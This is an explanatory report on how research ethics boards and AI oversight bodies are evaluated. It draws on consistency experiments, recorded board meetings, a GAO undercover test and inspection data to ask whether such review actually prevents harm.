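# What research ethics boards teach about testing whether AI oversight bodies reduce harm

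## What research ethics boards and AI oversight bodies do, and what it means to reduce harm

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve a study on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. Such boards have reviewed medical and behavioural research for about half a century. More recently, companies, hospitals, police forces and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have set up groups with a similar purpose for AI. An AI oversight body is any group that reviews, advises on or can stop the building or use of an AI system. It may be inside or outside the organisation that makes or uses the system.

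Research ethics boards and AI oversight bodies both exist to protect people, but they mostly record their own work, such as how many reviews they finished, how long the reviews took, and how many ended in approval. These figures do not show whether people were harmed less.

### How a research ethics board works

The American system took its legal form after a syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama, was exposed. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts that the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press reported on the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress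 required institutions that apply for federal health research money to have a review board. A national commission set out principles for research on people in the Belmont Report of 1979: respect for people's choices, protection from harm, and a fair spread of the burdens of research. The Common Rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017, puts those principles into regulations.

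Review begins when an investigator submits a protocol, the written plan of the study. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the board to have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are outside science, and someone with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest may answer questions about a study but may not help review it. A majority of the board must meet to discuss any study that poses more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than people face in daily life or in a routine examination. One experienced member can review many lower-risk studies alone, and some research, such as anonymous surveys, needs no board review.

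The members check that the plan keeps risks down, that participants will learn enough to decide whether to take part, and that the investigator is not picking people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. The board can then approve the protocol, require changes or turn it down. The investigator may enrol participants only after approval, and must then report unexpected problems and bring proposed changes to the board before making them, unless a change removes an immediate hazard. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, which is called continuing review.

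English practice is similar, with tighter deadlines. The Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Ethics Submission* explains that the Health Research Authority (HRA) runs the Research Ethics Service, which coordinates ethics review. ELFT's *HRA Approval*, a page from an East London health trust, says that for research in the National Health Service, HRA staff check governance and legal compliance while an independent research ethics committee gives the ethical opinion. Drug trials also need authorisation from the medicines regulator. For other studies, HRA's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs* gives the timetable in force since 28 April 2026. The committee confirms within seven days that the application is complete and sends its first response within 30 days after that. If it asks for more information, the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the study) has 60 days to reply, and the committee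 decides within ten days of a full answer. The sponsor can appeal against a refusal. Studies that raise no material ethical issues go to a sub-committee, which may work by email, according to the HRA.

A research ethics board's first response is usually a request for information or approval with conditions, outcomes that the University of St Andrews' *Review outcomes* describes as common. A board's final approval rate therefore doesn't show how much its review changed the research. A board that eventually approves nearly every application may have required major changes to the studies or only minor edits to the consent forms.

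Two federal bodies supervise the American boards: the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), for research that the health department conducts or funds, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for research on the products it regulates. Together they oversee about 2,300 boards. Their inspectors check whether a board follows the regulations. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP about seven, according to GAO. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported that OHRP had fallen to about ten staff in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. The regulations may also change, as the health department has given notice of a forthcoming revision to the Common Rule, according to Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*.

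### AI oversight bodies, and which of them can stop anything

AI oversight bodies have no common form, and their names are a poor guide to their powers. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gives the best description of internal review boards. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2023 with 17 people working with AI or data science, eight of whom had a review board at their organisation. Five of the eight boards, both of those in finance and three of the four in health, could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The government board, the technology company's board and the remaining health board could not.

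Formal power also does little if risky cases never reach the board. A veto over only the cases developers choose to submit is much weaker than a veto over all of them. Some of the boards reviewed every model, others read only documentation, and the health board without decision power took up a project only when developers asked it to.

Hospitals have had the most advice on how to oversee AI. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) suggests a governance committee that checks new tools for regulatory approval and security before use. For a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, the committee might then call for a quarterly report on accuracy, adverse events and near misses. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings at which doctors discuss deaths and complications, and proposes that a group operationally independent of developers and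 vendors review failures of clinical AI. Both papers propose designs and do not report results from using them.

Advisory committees cannot stop anything on their own. Microsoft, for example, set up its Aether committee to advise the company's leaders on AI, but they can decline its advice. Such a committee's influence depends on its access to executives and on the embarrassment its members could cause by resigning.

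Safety committees at AI developers are closer to the decision to release a model. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council makes recommendations on whether to continue developing or releasing a model. Such a committee can delay a release if the company's own rules give it that power, but the company can usually rewrite those rules. Anthropic also has a trust with the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trust can therefore change who sits on the board that oversees the people making release decisions, but it has no vote on any particular model.

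Outside evaluators, such as audit firms, research groups and government testing institutes, examine a system and report what they find. The developer is free to proceed unless a law, a regulator or a contract attaches consequences to the report. A contract can make an outside body's decisions binding. Meta's Oversight Board is legally separate from the company, but its rulings on individual pieces of content bind Facebook and Instagram. External audits were rare among the organisations Hadley and colleagues covered. Only the interviewees in finance reported using them, and one interviewee complained that audit paperwork is no use once lawyers have placed it under legal privilege.

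### Three kinds of measure

Structure measures describe who sits on a board, what training they have and what the board may decide. Process measures count or rate what a board does, such as how many reviews it completes, how many days they take and whether the forms are in order. Outcome measures describe what happens to the people the board is meant to protect, such as the injury rate among participants or the share of participants who understood what they had agreed to.

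Attempts to measure outcomes can easily end up measuring the other two instead. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advised the US health department on research protections until the administration disbanded it in 2025, tried to describe an effective IRB. It acknowledged that training and accreditation are proxies, and it called the education of members a surrogate endpoint. Its list of possible standards includes avoiding preventable harm. Yet to measure adherence to the principles behind that standard, the committee gave the examples of inspectors' forms and letters about whether boards had applied the principles properly, which are measures of process.

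Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. When OHRP asked SACHRP about effectiveness, it offered several definitions, among them avoiding harm, securing informed consent, treating people fairly and applying the rules more consistently. A board can succeed by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, a study that deceives people without injuring them still wrongs them, so a board that prevents the deception has done its job even though the number of injuries does not change. Anyone who counts only injuries will undervalue such a board. But a board cannot avoid evaluation by saying that it protects rights, since researchers can check whether participants understood the consent form just as they can check for injuries.

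### From a review to a harm that does not happen

Once the harm in question is fixed, the quantity of interest is simple to write down:

*prevented harm = expected harm without the board − harm with the board*

Nobody observes the first term, because the board either reviewed a given study or AI system or did not. To estimate it, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar cases that had no review or a different one. The difference can also be negative, for instance if a board delays a safety improvement or requires a consent form so long that participants miss the most important risk.

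A board can reduce harm directly or indirectly. It does so directly only if its members find a flaw and recommend a change, the people running the project make that change (called adoption), and the change works. The indirect way is deterrence: investigators and engineers who know that a board will review their plans may drop or fix the bad ones before submitting them.

Suppose that 100 flawed proposals reach a board in a year, and that each would injure two people if it went ahead unchanged, for a total of 200 injuries. The board spots the flaw in 60 proposals and asks for a change in 50 of them. The project teams make the change in 40, which halves the expected injuries from each of those proposals. The board's detection rate, the share of flawed proposals that it flags, is 60 percent, but it prevents only 40 of the 200 injuries, or 20 percent.

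Suppose the board's existence also kept researchers from submitting 20 equally bad proposals. That would prevent another 40 injuries, as many as the board's reviews prevented, and none of them would appear in its files. This deterrence is the strongest reason to think that boards may do more good than their records can show. However, the prospect of review can also deter sound studies, and the files would not show that loss either.

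The power to stop a project mainly affects whether its team adopts the changes a board requests. An IRB can withhold approval until the investigator rewrites the protocol, so nearly all its changes are adopted on paper, whereas an advisory committee depends on the team's goodwill. Even with an IRB, a researcher can add a warning to the consent form and then hurry patients past it. The power to stop a project also does not help when board members fail to notice a flaw.

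### The proposal to copy IRBs

Some writers on AI governance treat it as proven that ethics boards work. *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a 2021 article from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, calls IRBs "proven effective" at reducing ethical risks in medicine and recommends that organisations using AI set up their own. Hadley and colleagues also describe IRBs as proven to make research safer for participants, but conclude that IRBs alone are not enough for AI. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want institutions to be able to veto the transfer and deployment of AI research that could contribute to weapons or surveillance, and cite IRBs as a precedent that has "demonstrably constrained research harms".

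The evidence they give for that last claim is that studies now rarely involve deception and harm on the scale of Tuskegee or the Nazi medical experiments. That is true, and boards may be the reason, but newspapers, lawsuits, or a change in what doctors think they may do to patients could also explain it. According to SACHRP, the first American guidelines for protecting research subjects date from 1953, and in 1966 the National Institutes of Health extended them to the institutions it funded. The Tuskegee study continued despite both, and the men got penicillin because of press coverage. Since some protections already existed before 1974, comparing the years before and after cannot isolate what the boards added.

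GAO found that neither OHRP nor the FDA, the federal agencies that supervise IRBs, had assessed how well IRB review protects people. Researchers have studied this by giving several boards the same study to review, sitting in on meetings, and looking for harm to participants. Their results are the right evidence for judging whether IRB review is "proven" to protect people.

Even a good result for IRBs would apply only partly to AI. An IRB protects particular people in a study with a protocol and an end date, and the study cannot legally start without the IRB's approval. The Common Rule covers research, which it defines as systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, so it mostly doesn't cover a company that puts a product on sale. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the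 rule also excludes research on data that cannot readily identify anyone. That exclusion covers much of the material developers use to build AI. The same paper leaves open whether the protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private data to develop AI.

AI often harms people who never agreed to be involved. A faulty face-recognition match, for example, hurts the person the police arrest, who is not the customer and may not know that the system exists. An oversight body that copied the IRB model could exclude such harms, because boards are told not to count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge from a study (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that IRBs have no say over what others do with published findings.

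The other weakness of IRBs, according to people interviewed by Hadley and colleagues, is that they are not built for the long monitoring a deployed system needs. An investigator who alters a protocol must go back to the board, but an AI system can change through retraining, through a supplier's update, or because people start using it in ways its makers did not intend. Such changes can make a review out of date within months.

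Reductions in harm are harder to measure for an AI system in general use than for a clinical trial. A trial has a list of participants, so a researcher can divide the number injured by the number enrolled. An AI system has no such list, so researchers have to divide its harms by exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur, such as miles driven, patients treated or conversations held. Without that figure, a fall in reported injuries after a board begins work could mean that the system became safer or only that fewer people used it.

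## Experiments that put the same study before several boards

The simplest experiment on research ethics boards is to send one protocol to several of them and compare their answers. Because the protocol is the same, any difference comes from the boards or from how the researchers dealt with them. This measures consistency, meaning how far boards reach the same decision for the same reasons. If the researchers write known flaws into the protocol (a seeded case), they can also calculate a detection rate.

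These experiments test only whether boards notice a flaw, which is the first step towards preventing harm. They do not measure prevented harm, because nobody enrols in a study as a result of a test review.

### Three flawed protocols at American universities

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published an early test of this kind in 1982. They sent three protocols to the IRBs of 32 major universities with medical colleges, and 22 of the boards reviewed them. According to a summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

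Goldman and Katz found that the boards largely agreed in withholding approval but gave different reasons. According to the National Academies summary, however, a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Both accounts can be right if boards accepted a protocol's design but withheld approval because of its consent form. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, though they did not identify the same gaps in them.

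A board's reasons matter as much as its decision, because investigators usually fix little beyond what the board objected to. Suppose a board overlooks a dangerous design but withholds approval because the consent form is missing a line. The investigator adds the line, the board approves, and participants face the same danger. In a tally of first decisions, the board would still count as having stopped a flawed protocol.

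The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design is not an IRB's job, and that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent. On this view, a board that approved a badly designed study had not missed anything it was supposed to catch. That is hard to reconcile with the federal rules, which require boards to weigh the risks to participants against the knowledge a study may produce, since a study that cannot answer its own question produces none. But the objection still matters for measurement, because anyone who calculates a detection rate must first decide which flaws the board was supposed to look for.

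### One neonatal trial and 12 English committees

Boards that have agreed to take part in a test may read more carefully than usual. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) avoided this in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* by keeping committee members unaware that they were reviewing a test application. The HRA asked 88 committees in advance whether they would join a blinded exercise, and 27 agreed. The researchers then sent an identical application to 12 of them. Four committee administrators noticed the duplicates, and the HRA told them about the test so that the members would not find out.

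The application described a real trial the team was planning. Premature babies often need blood transfusions. Some British hospitals stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. The worry is necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. The trial would randomly assign about 4,500 babies to either practice.

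To make the trial cheap and quick, the team took all its data from existing electronic records and cut the parents' information sheet to two pages. The sheet also suggested that babies might be safer inside the trial than outside it. Most controversially, the trial used opt-out consent, in which staff would explain the study to parents and enrol the baby unless a parent objected. When committees challenged any of these features, the researchers defended it with standardised replies, but they gave way on other requests.

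In the end, nine committees approved the trial and three refused it because it used opt-out consent. One called it "recruitment without consent". Another reasoned that staff should ask parents for consent because they had the opportunity to do so. The third accepted that some studies could justify an opt-out but did not believe this one did, and gave no further explanation.

No committee objected to the use of electronic records. Ten objected to the passage about the benefits of taking part, several of them because it might put pressure on parents, and the committees that approved the trial accepted a milder wording. Eight committees raised some query about the opt-out, according to the paper's table, although its abstract says nine. The other four had no concerns about the opt-out, but three committees rejected the trial because of it.

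Some of the smaller demands contradicted each other. One committee wanted the information sheet rewritten to follow national guidance and cover everything pertinent. Another found the same two-page sheet long and complex, and asked for a shorter one. Both dropped their requests after the researchers explained their reasons, but a less persistent team would have had a different sheet depending on which committee reviewed its study.

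The researchers' persistence also affected the final decisions. One committee first wrote that the opt-out did not seem ethical and that the researchers should change it to an opt-in, but it approved the trial after they sent more data. Another committee first made much the same demand and eventually refused approval. The researchers' replies ranged from 164 words for one committee to 5,227 for another, so the nine approvals partly reflect how persistently and how well they argued their case.

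Gale and colleagues regard the refusals as the problem, since parents had helped to design the trial and thought the opt-out appropriate. Someone who thinks parents should always give active consent would say instead that the nine committees that allowed the opt-out were wrong. Both feeding practices were already in common use, so the trial exposed babies to no new treatment. The experiment is good evidence of how committees handle a contested question about consent, at least among the minority that volunteered, but weak evidence of whether they would stop a dangerous trial.

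### Scoring the reasons that committees give

In *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) tried to measure how much committees overlap in the issues they raise. They used the published papers from the neonatal test and the minutes of two Shared Ethical Debates. The HRA runs these debates as an internal check on consistency. It sends a real application that has already been decided to around 20 committees, which review it at their meetings and send in their minutes.

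One debate concerned a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, which 15 committees reviewed. The other, with 20 committees, concerned a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. Trace and Kolstoe calculated their score in four steps:

1. Sort every comment in the minutes into themes, such as insurance or the limits of confidentiality.
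2. Call a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees in that exercise raised it.
3. For each committee, divide the number of top themes it raised by the number of all themes it raised.
4. Average the results across the committees in the exercise.

A committee that raised only top themes would score 1, and one that raised none of them would score 0. The highest score was 0.60, from a committee discussing the neonatal trial that raised ten themes, six of them top themes. The lowest was 0.14, from two committees discussing the herbal medicine trial that each raised 35 themes, five of them top themes. The averages were 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the neonatal trial. On average, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the themes a committee raised were left out by most of the others.

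That sounds alarming, but much of the disagreement was about trivia. In the herbal medicine debate the committees raised 130 themes between them, and 37 of these were updates or clarifications to the participant information sheet. The score gives a spelling correction the same weight as a safety problem. In the sleep box debate, typing errors and formatting even made the list of top themes, because 12 of the 20 committees mentioned them. (That list also includes four themes that exactly half of the committees raised, so the rule in practice was half or more.)

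In other ways the score overstates agreement. Trace and Kolstoe counted which subjects a committee discussed, regardless of what it said about them, so committees that disagreed could score as if they agreed. For example, some committees thought including vulnerable young mothers in the sleep box study was a problem, while others thought it was necessary.

A more serious drawback for studying harm is that a committee lowers its score when it spots a danger the others overlooked. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that a committee far out of line with the rest might need training or mentoring, but it might also be the only one that read the safety data properly. The score measures how much the committees' lists overlap, so somebody still has to check whether the items on them matter.

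The Shared Ethical Debates also differ from real reviews. The members knew they were taking part in an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that this led some committees to overdo their comments and others to make little effort. The committees could not question the researchers either, so they could not clear up misunderstandings before deciding.

### How much agreement is more than chance

Another way to measure consistency is to ask how often two committees, drawn at random, would give a study the same decision. Twelve committees make 66 possible pairs. In the neonatal test, the nine that approved form 36 pairs that agree, and the three that refused form another three. That makes 39 of 66, or 59 percent. The same sum for the two Shared Ethical Debates gives these results:

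| Study | Decisions | Pairs that agree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neonatal trial | 9 approved, 3 refused | 39 of 66 | 59% |
| Herbal medicine | 9 asked for changes or information, 6 refused | 51 of 105 | 49% |
| Sleep boxes | 15 asked for changes or information, 5 refused | 115 of 190 | 61% |

The figures for the neonatal trial count final decisions, while those for the debates count first responses. The first round of the neonatal test would make a fairer comparison, but the published accounts conflict. Gale and colleagues report one outright refusal and 11 requests for written answers. Trace and Kolstoe describe one outright approval, one refusal and 10 requests. Elsewhere in the same paper, they mention three immediate approvals. Both papers give the same final count.

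Committees would sometimes agree even if they ignored the content of applications. If each committee refused a quarter of its applications by lottery, two committees would reach the same decision on about 63 percent of them (0.75 × 0.75 for both approving, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for both refusing). The 59 percent agreement in the neonatal test is no better than that.

This comparison does not show that the committees decided at random, because it always comes out this way when there is only one application. However the committees split, the share of agreeing pairs is at or just below what random decisions with the same refusal rate would give. Agreement beyond chance can only appear across several applications, when committees approve the same ones and refuse the same others.

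In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues had three committees in the English Midlands each review the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. Each applicant received a decision from only one committee. The other two reviewed the application as an unmarked dummy among their ordinary work. The committees had consented to the project, but members could only guess which applications were dummies.

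All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. To allow for chance, Angell and colleagues used a statistic called kappa:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In this test, the researchers grouped the single outright approval with the requests for changes, and 41 of the 54 pairs of decisions matched, or 76 percent. Chance alone would have produced about 66 percent, because the committees asked for changes to most of what they saw. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, 0.10, divided by the most that was possible, 0.34, or about 0.29. Angell and colleagues describe this as "slight" agreement.

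Even that is uncertain, because there were only 18 applications. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, or from no real agreement to a good deal of it. The committees also had few chances to agree on a refusal, since only nine of the 54 decisions were refusals. Only one application was refused by all three committees.

Two committees may both ask for changes but want quite different ones, so matching decisions can hide disagreement about what is wrong. *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) looked at the 54 letters that three committees wrote about the same 18 applications. The committees most often raised problems with informed consent, followed by scientific design and then the care and protection of participants.

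### The undercover test of 2009

The GAO ran an undercover test in which the right answer was clear, whereas nobody knew the right answer in the tests on English committees. Kutz told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* (2009) how investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The treatment involved pouring a litre of liquid into the patient's abdomen, according to *IRB Found Coasting Through* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2009). The chairman of the congressional subcommittee said the protocol was based on a study of a real product, which the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections.

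The investigators sent the protocol to three independent IRBs, meaning private boards outside the organisation doing the research. One of them, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously after asking for little more than simpler language in the consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, though a search of the agency's online database would have exposed it. It also never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

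The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators could not fake the answers, and the GAO withdrew the protocol. One board asked for the animal results. A member of the other later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The detection rate was therefore two out of three, but this figure deserves very little weight. One failure among three randomly chosen boards would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent, and the GAO did not choose at random. It searched online for independent boards and picked three with lighter initial paperwork than the rest. Erica Heath, who ran a competing board, told Applied Clinical Trials that the GAO had reviewed "the low-hanging fruit of the industry", and that two of the three had still not approved the study.

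Heath is right that the test cannot show how common such failures are. But the GAO chose boards by looking for those likely to give it the least trouble, and a sponsor with a bad protocol can do the same. The choice was therefore realistic for testing what a dishonest or incompetent sponsor could get past review. According to Kutz, Coast had also approved trials of experimental drugs for major pharmaceutical companies, so it was not a fringe board. After the hearing, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. Coast stopped accepting new studies, and soon closed and moved its ongoing trials to other boards.

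The GAO did not send the boards a sound protocol for comparison, so a board that objected to everything would have passed the test. For the same reason, the test does not measure the false alarm rate, the share of sound studies that a board wrongly flags.

### One protocol at 66 hospitals

Studies that run at many hospitals often need approval from many boards, so researchers can compare the boards without setting up an experiment. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, collected the paperwork for a study that followed patients with traumatic brain injuries at 66 centres in 18 countries. No board rejected the study, but approval took from one day, in Serbia and Romania, to 535 days, at a British centre, with a median of 114 days.

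The boards disagreed even about what kind of study it was. Boards in 14 countries classed it as observational, meaning researchers only record what happens to patients. Those in France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and those in the Netherlands and Serbia classed it as something in between.

Differences between national laws may account for much of this variation, so comparisons within one country are more informative. Even within the United States, boards have disagreed about how closely to review the same study. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) describes a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that researchers submitted to 31 American boards. Seven decided that it posed minimal risk and gave it a quick review, which took 32 days on average. The other 24 gave it a full review, which took an average of 82 days. *IRB differences hamper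 multicenter trials* reports that in another American study, at 68 hospitals, some boards exempted the protocol from review, while 17 percent required the full board to discuss it.

The lack of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems, because an observational study poses little danger and boards that approved everything would have produced the same result. The approvals are also not always independent. When Kästner and colleagues submitted two studies to 35 German and Austrian boards, each study went to the other boards only after the board at the coordinating hospital had approved it. Four boards accepted the earlier decision without reviewing the study themselves, and no board objected to either study.

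The coordinating boards asked for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other, while none of the later boards asked for more than ten. The first review may have fixed most of the problems, or the later boards may have been less strict once they saw that another board had approved the study. Across both studies, the boards requested 65 changes to the consent documents. Of these, 23 concerned readability and grammar, and two concerned the risks of the intervention.

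### Consistency and correctness

If an application has one right decision, a split among boards shows the minimum number that were wrong. In the neonatal test, at least three of the 12 committees made the wrong final decision, or nine if the refusals were right. In the herbal medicine trial, at least six of 15 committees responded wrongly if a refusal and a request for changes cannot both be reasonable.

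Agreement sets no such minimum, because boards can all be right or all be wrong. None of the three boards in the undercover test questioned the lead researcher's forged medical licence or invented career, so they were consistent on that point but all wrong. Training boards to follow the same checklist could make them more consistent while they all still miss the same problems.

Some disagreement between boards is also reasonable. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* describes a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. They can follow a fixed procedure, which guarantees consistency but leaves out morally relevant facts, or they can use discretion, which takes those facts into account but makes decisions less consistent. Judges face the same choice when they sentence criminals. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, similarly argues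 that different outcomes need not be a sign of failure, and that a fair procedure matters most.

The usual practical argument for local judgement is that a board knows its own hospital and patients. It may know that a clinic is too short of staff to monitor a risky drug, or that many patients will need a translator. A board elsewhere could rightly approve the same protocol, because the study would be safer there.

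Local knowledge does not explain the results of the neonatal test, though. None of the three refusals was based on conditions at a particular hospital, and in England one committee's opinion covers a trial at every site. The committees disagreed about whether enrolling a baby by default respects its parents. Thoughtful people can differ on that principle, and more evidence would not necessarily resolve their disagreement. By contrast, whether the FDA has cleared a device is a question of fact. Angell and colleagues make a similar distinction between differences in moral judgement, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, and differences caused by carelessness or conflicts of interest, which boards should reduce.

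The committees also don't always pass McGuinness's test of fair procedure. Under a fair procedure, applicants should at least learn why they were refused. But Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes of the herbal medicine debate why some committees had refused the trial when others, after similar discussions, asked for changes.

Disagreement can be useful when several boards review the same study. If each of three boards independently catches 60 percent of flawed studies, 94 percent will be caught by at least one board. Multi-site trials reviewed by a single board lose this extra protection. But false alarms also add up. If each board wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound studies, 27 percent of sound studies will draw an objection from at least one. Real boards gain less than this calculation suggests because they tend to overlook the same things, as they did with the forged licence.

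To test whether boards are right, and not just whether they agree, an evaluator has to send them cases with known answers, some flawed and some sound. A company's internal AI oversight board normally sees only that company's systems, and no other board reviews the same cases, so the evaluator has to set up the comparison. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues described judge an algorithm from its documentation alone, so several could review the same test case without anyone having to build the system.

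## Observed meetings, inspections and quality scores: what boards attend to and what gets measured

The test reviews compared boards' decisions. Researchers have to watch real meetings to learn what members discuss before deciding.

### What members discuss

For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 IRB meetings at ten leading American academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The boards reviewed 104 protocols. The researchers checked every application against seven criteria in the Common Rule, such as keeping risks low and choosing participants fairly. When an application had not adequately dealt with a relevant criterion, they checked the recording to see whether the board had raised it.

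Members discussed informed consent in 102 of the 104 reviews, or 98 percent, and in 92 they asked questions about it or requested changes. They were less thorough on the other six criteria. In this table, a "gap" is a relevant topic that the application did not cover adequately:

| Topic | Protocols with a gap | Gaps the board never discussed | Share of gaps | Share of all 104 protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
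| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 | 57% | 50% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 | 54% | 31% |
| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 | 60% | 30% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 | 21% | 16% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 | 25% | 13% |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 | 13% | 7% |

The 98 percent for consent is not comparable with the other figures because it covers all 104 reviews, including any where the application had already handled consent well. The figures for the other topics cover only applications with a gap. The last column shows undiscussed gaps as a share of all 104 protocols, which gives a better idea of how often boards missed them. For half of the protocols, the application did not adequately compare risks with benefits and nobody at the meeting brought it up. That is a serious omission, because the federal rules require boards to make this comparison.

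In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Charles Lidz suggests that boards often take a study's benefit for granted because they assume research is a good thing. He adds that boards find it very hard to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything. He also found that some applications excluded whole groups of people without explanation, and that boards often did not object.

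When nobody mentions a topic, members may have read the protocol beforehand and found the risks plainly acceptable, or the board's staff may have settled the matter with the investigator. But the researchers counted only topics that the application had left open, and Lidz thinks the committee itself needs to assess them. The boards also knew they were being recorded and belonged to leading hospitals, so typical boards that aren't being recorded may well miss more.

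Discussion does not guarantee protection either. Boards talked about minimising risk in 65 of the 82 protocols with a gap on that topic, and in two of those they raised the issue without resolving it. The researchers did not follow the participants, so nobody knows whether the undiscussed gaps hurt anyone. Lidz called the discussions thoughtful and serious. He proposes giving the chair a checklist and having staff handle routine matters so that members have more time for safety.

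*Institutional Review Board Assessment*, a 2020 paper on balancing efficiency and quality, points out that a few board members often dominate because of their authority, expertise or personality. An attendance list can therefore show that the required outside member attended, but not whether anybody listened to them. The paper suggests reviewing minutes or recordings, or regularly asking members whether they feel heard.

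Laura Stark of Vanderbilt University studied three boards from the inside and interviewed their members. Her account appears in OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), a webinar record. She found that boards rely on their own past decisions about similar studies, which she calls local precedents. Two boards can therefore disagree about a protocol even when each is consistent with its own precedents. This may explain some of the disagreement in the test reviews, although a board can also be consistent in following a bad precedent.

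### What boards do to consent forms

In a 1969 survey of 300 medical boards, summarised by the National Academies, 34 percent had never modified or rejected a project. In the meetings that Lidz and his team later recorded, members questioned or changed something about consent in 88 percent of reviews. It is much less clear whether participants understand more as a result.

Some of the edits seem to have made forms worse. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (2013) examined forms for trials run by national research groups sponsored by the National Cancer Institute. The forms seemed to become longer and less readable as they passed from the national groups to local boards, and readability varied widely between institutions. The paper recommends that local boards change the national version as little as possible.

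A researcher named Katz had a similar experience with a study that interviewed foreign-born tuberculosis patients at 22 sites in the United States and Canada, using consent documents in ten languages. In Relias Media's *IRBs tie up study with informed consent changes*, she says that most of the changes boards wanted had little to do with participants' safety and seemed meant more to protect the institution. As an applicant, Katz had to carry out the changes, so she is hardly neutral. But she also sits on an IRB, and says she now suggests new wording only when it concerns something central to the study.

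The German and Austrian boards described earlier also asked for many more changes to grammar and readability than to the description of the risks. Even the boards' own standard wording is hard to read. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) cites a 2003 study in which the approved text in consent templates on 61 medical schools' websites had an average reading grade level of 10.6. It also cites a 1992 national survey in which nearly half of adults struggled with text at the eighth-grade level.

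Reading grades and page counts are only proxies for how well a form informs participants. A reading grade depends on features such as word and sentence length, so a short, simple form that leaves out a fatal risk would score well. Adding that risk could help participants more than 50 grammar corrections. A fairer test of the board's edits would give some people the form as the investigator submitted it and others the form as the board approved it, then ask both groups what they had agreed to.

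### What inspectors check

Federal inspectors could in principle correct for what boards neglect. The FDA completed 1,599 inspections of 1,054 IRBs between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, according to GAO. OHRP completed 88. At that rate, it would need more than two centuries to visit every organisation whose boards it oversees. Of the 88 inspections, 59 followed an allegation and only 29 were routine.

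An FDA inspector visits the board, interviews staff and members, and reads its written procedures, membership lists, up to 12 months of minutes and up to three protocols. OHRP inspects more thoroughly, sending eight to ten people who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and at least six months of minutes, interview researchers as well as board members, and watch one or two meetings.

The FDA gave its most serious classification, "official action indicated", to 68 inspections, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent include some in which inspectors saw objectionable practices that fell below the threshold for regulatory action. OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 percent of its routine inspections. These figures show how much an inspection result depends on what the inspectors look at and what they count as a failure. They cannot show how common bad review is, because the two agencies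 use different thresholds and visit different kinds of institution.

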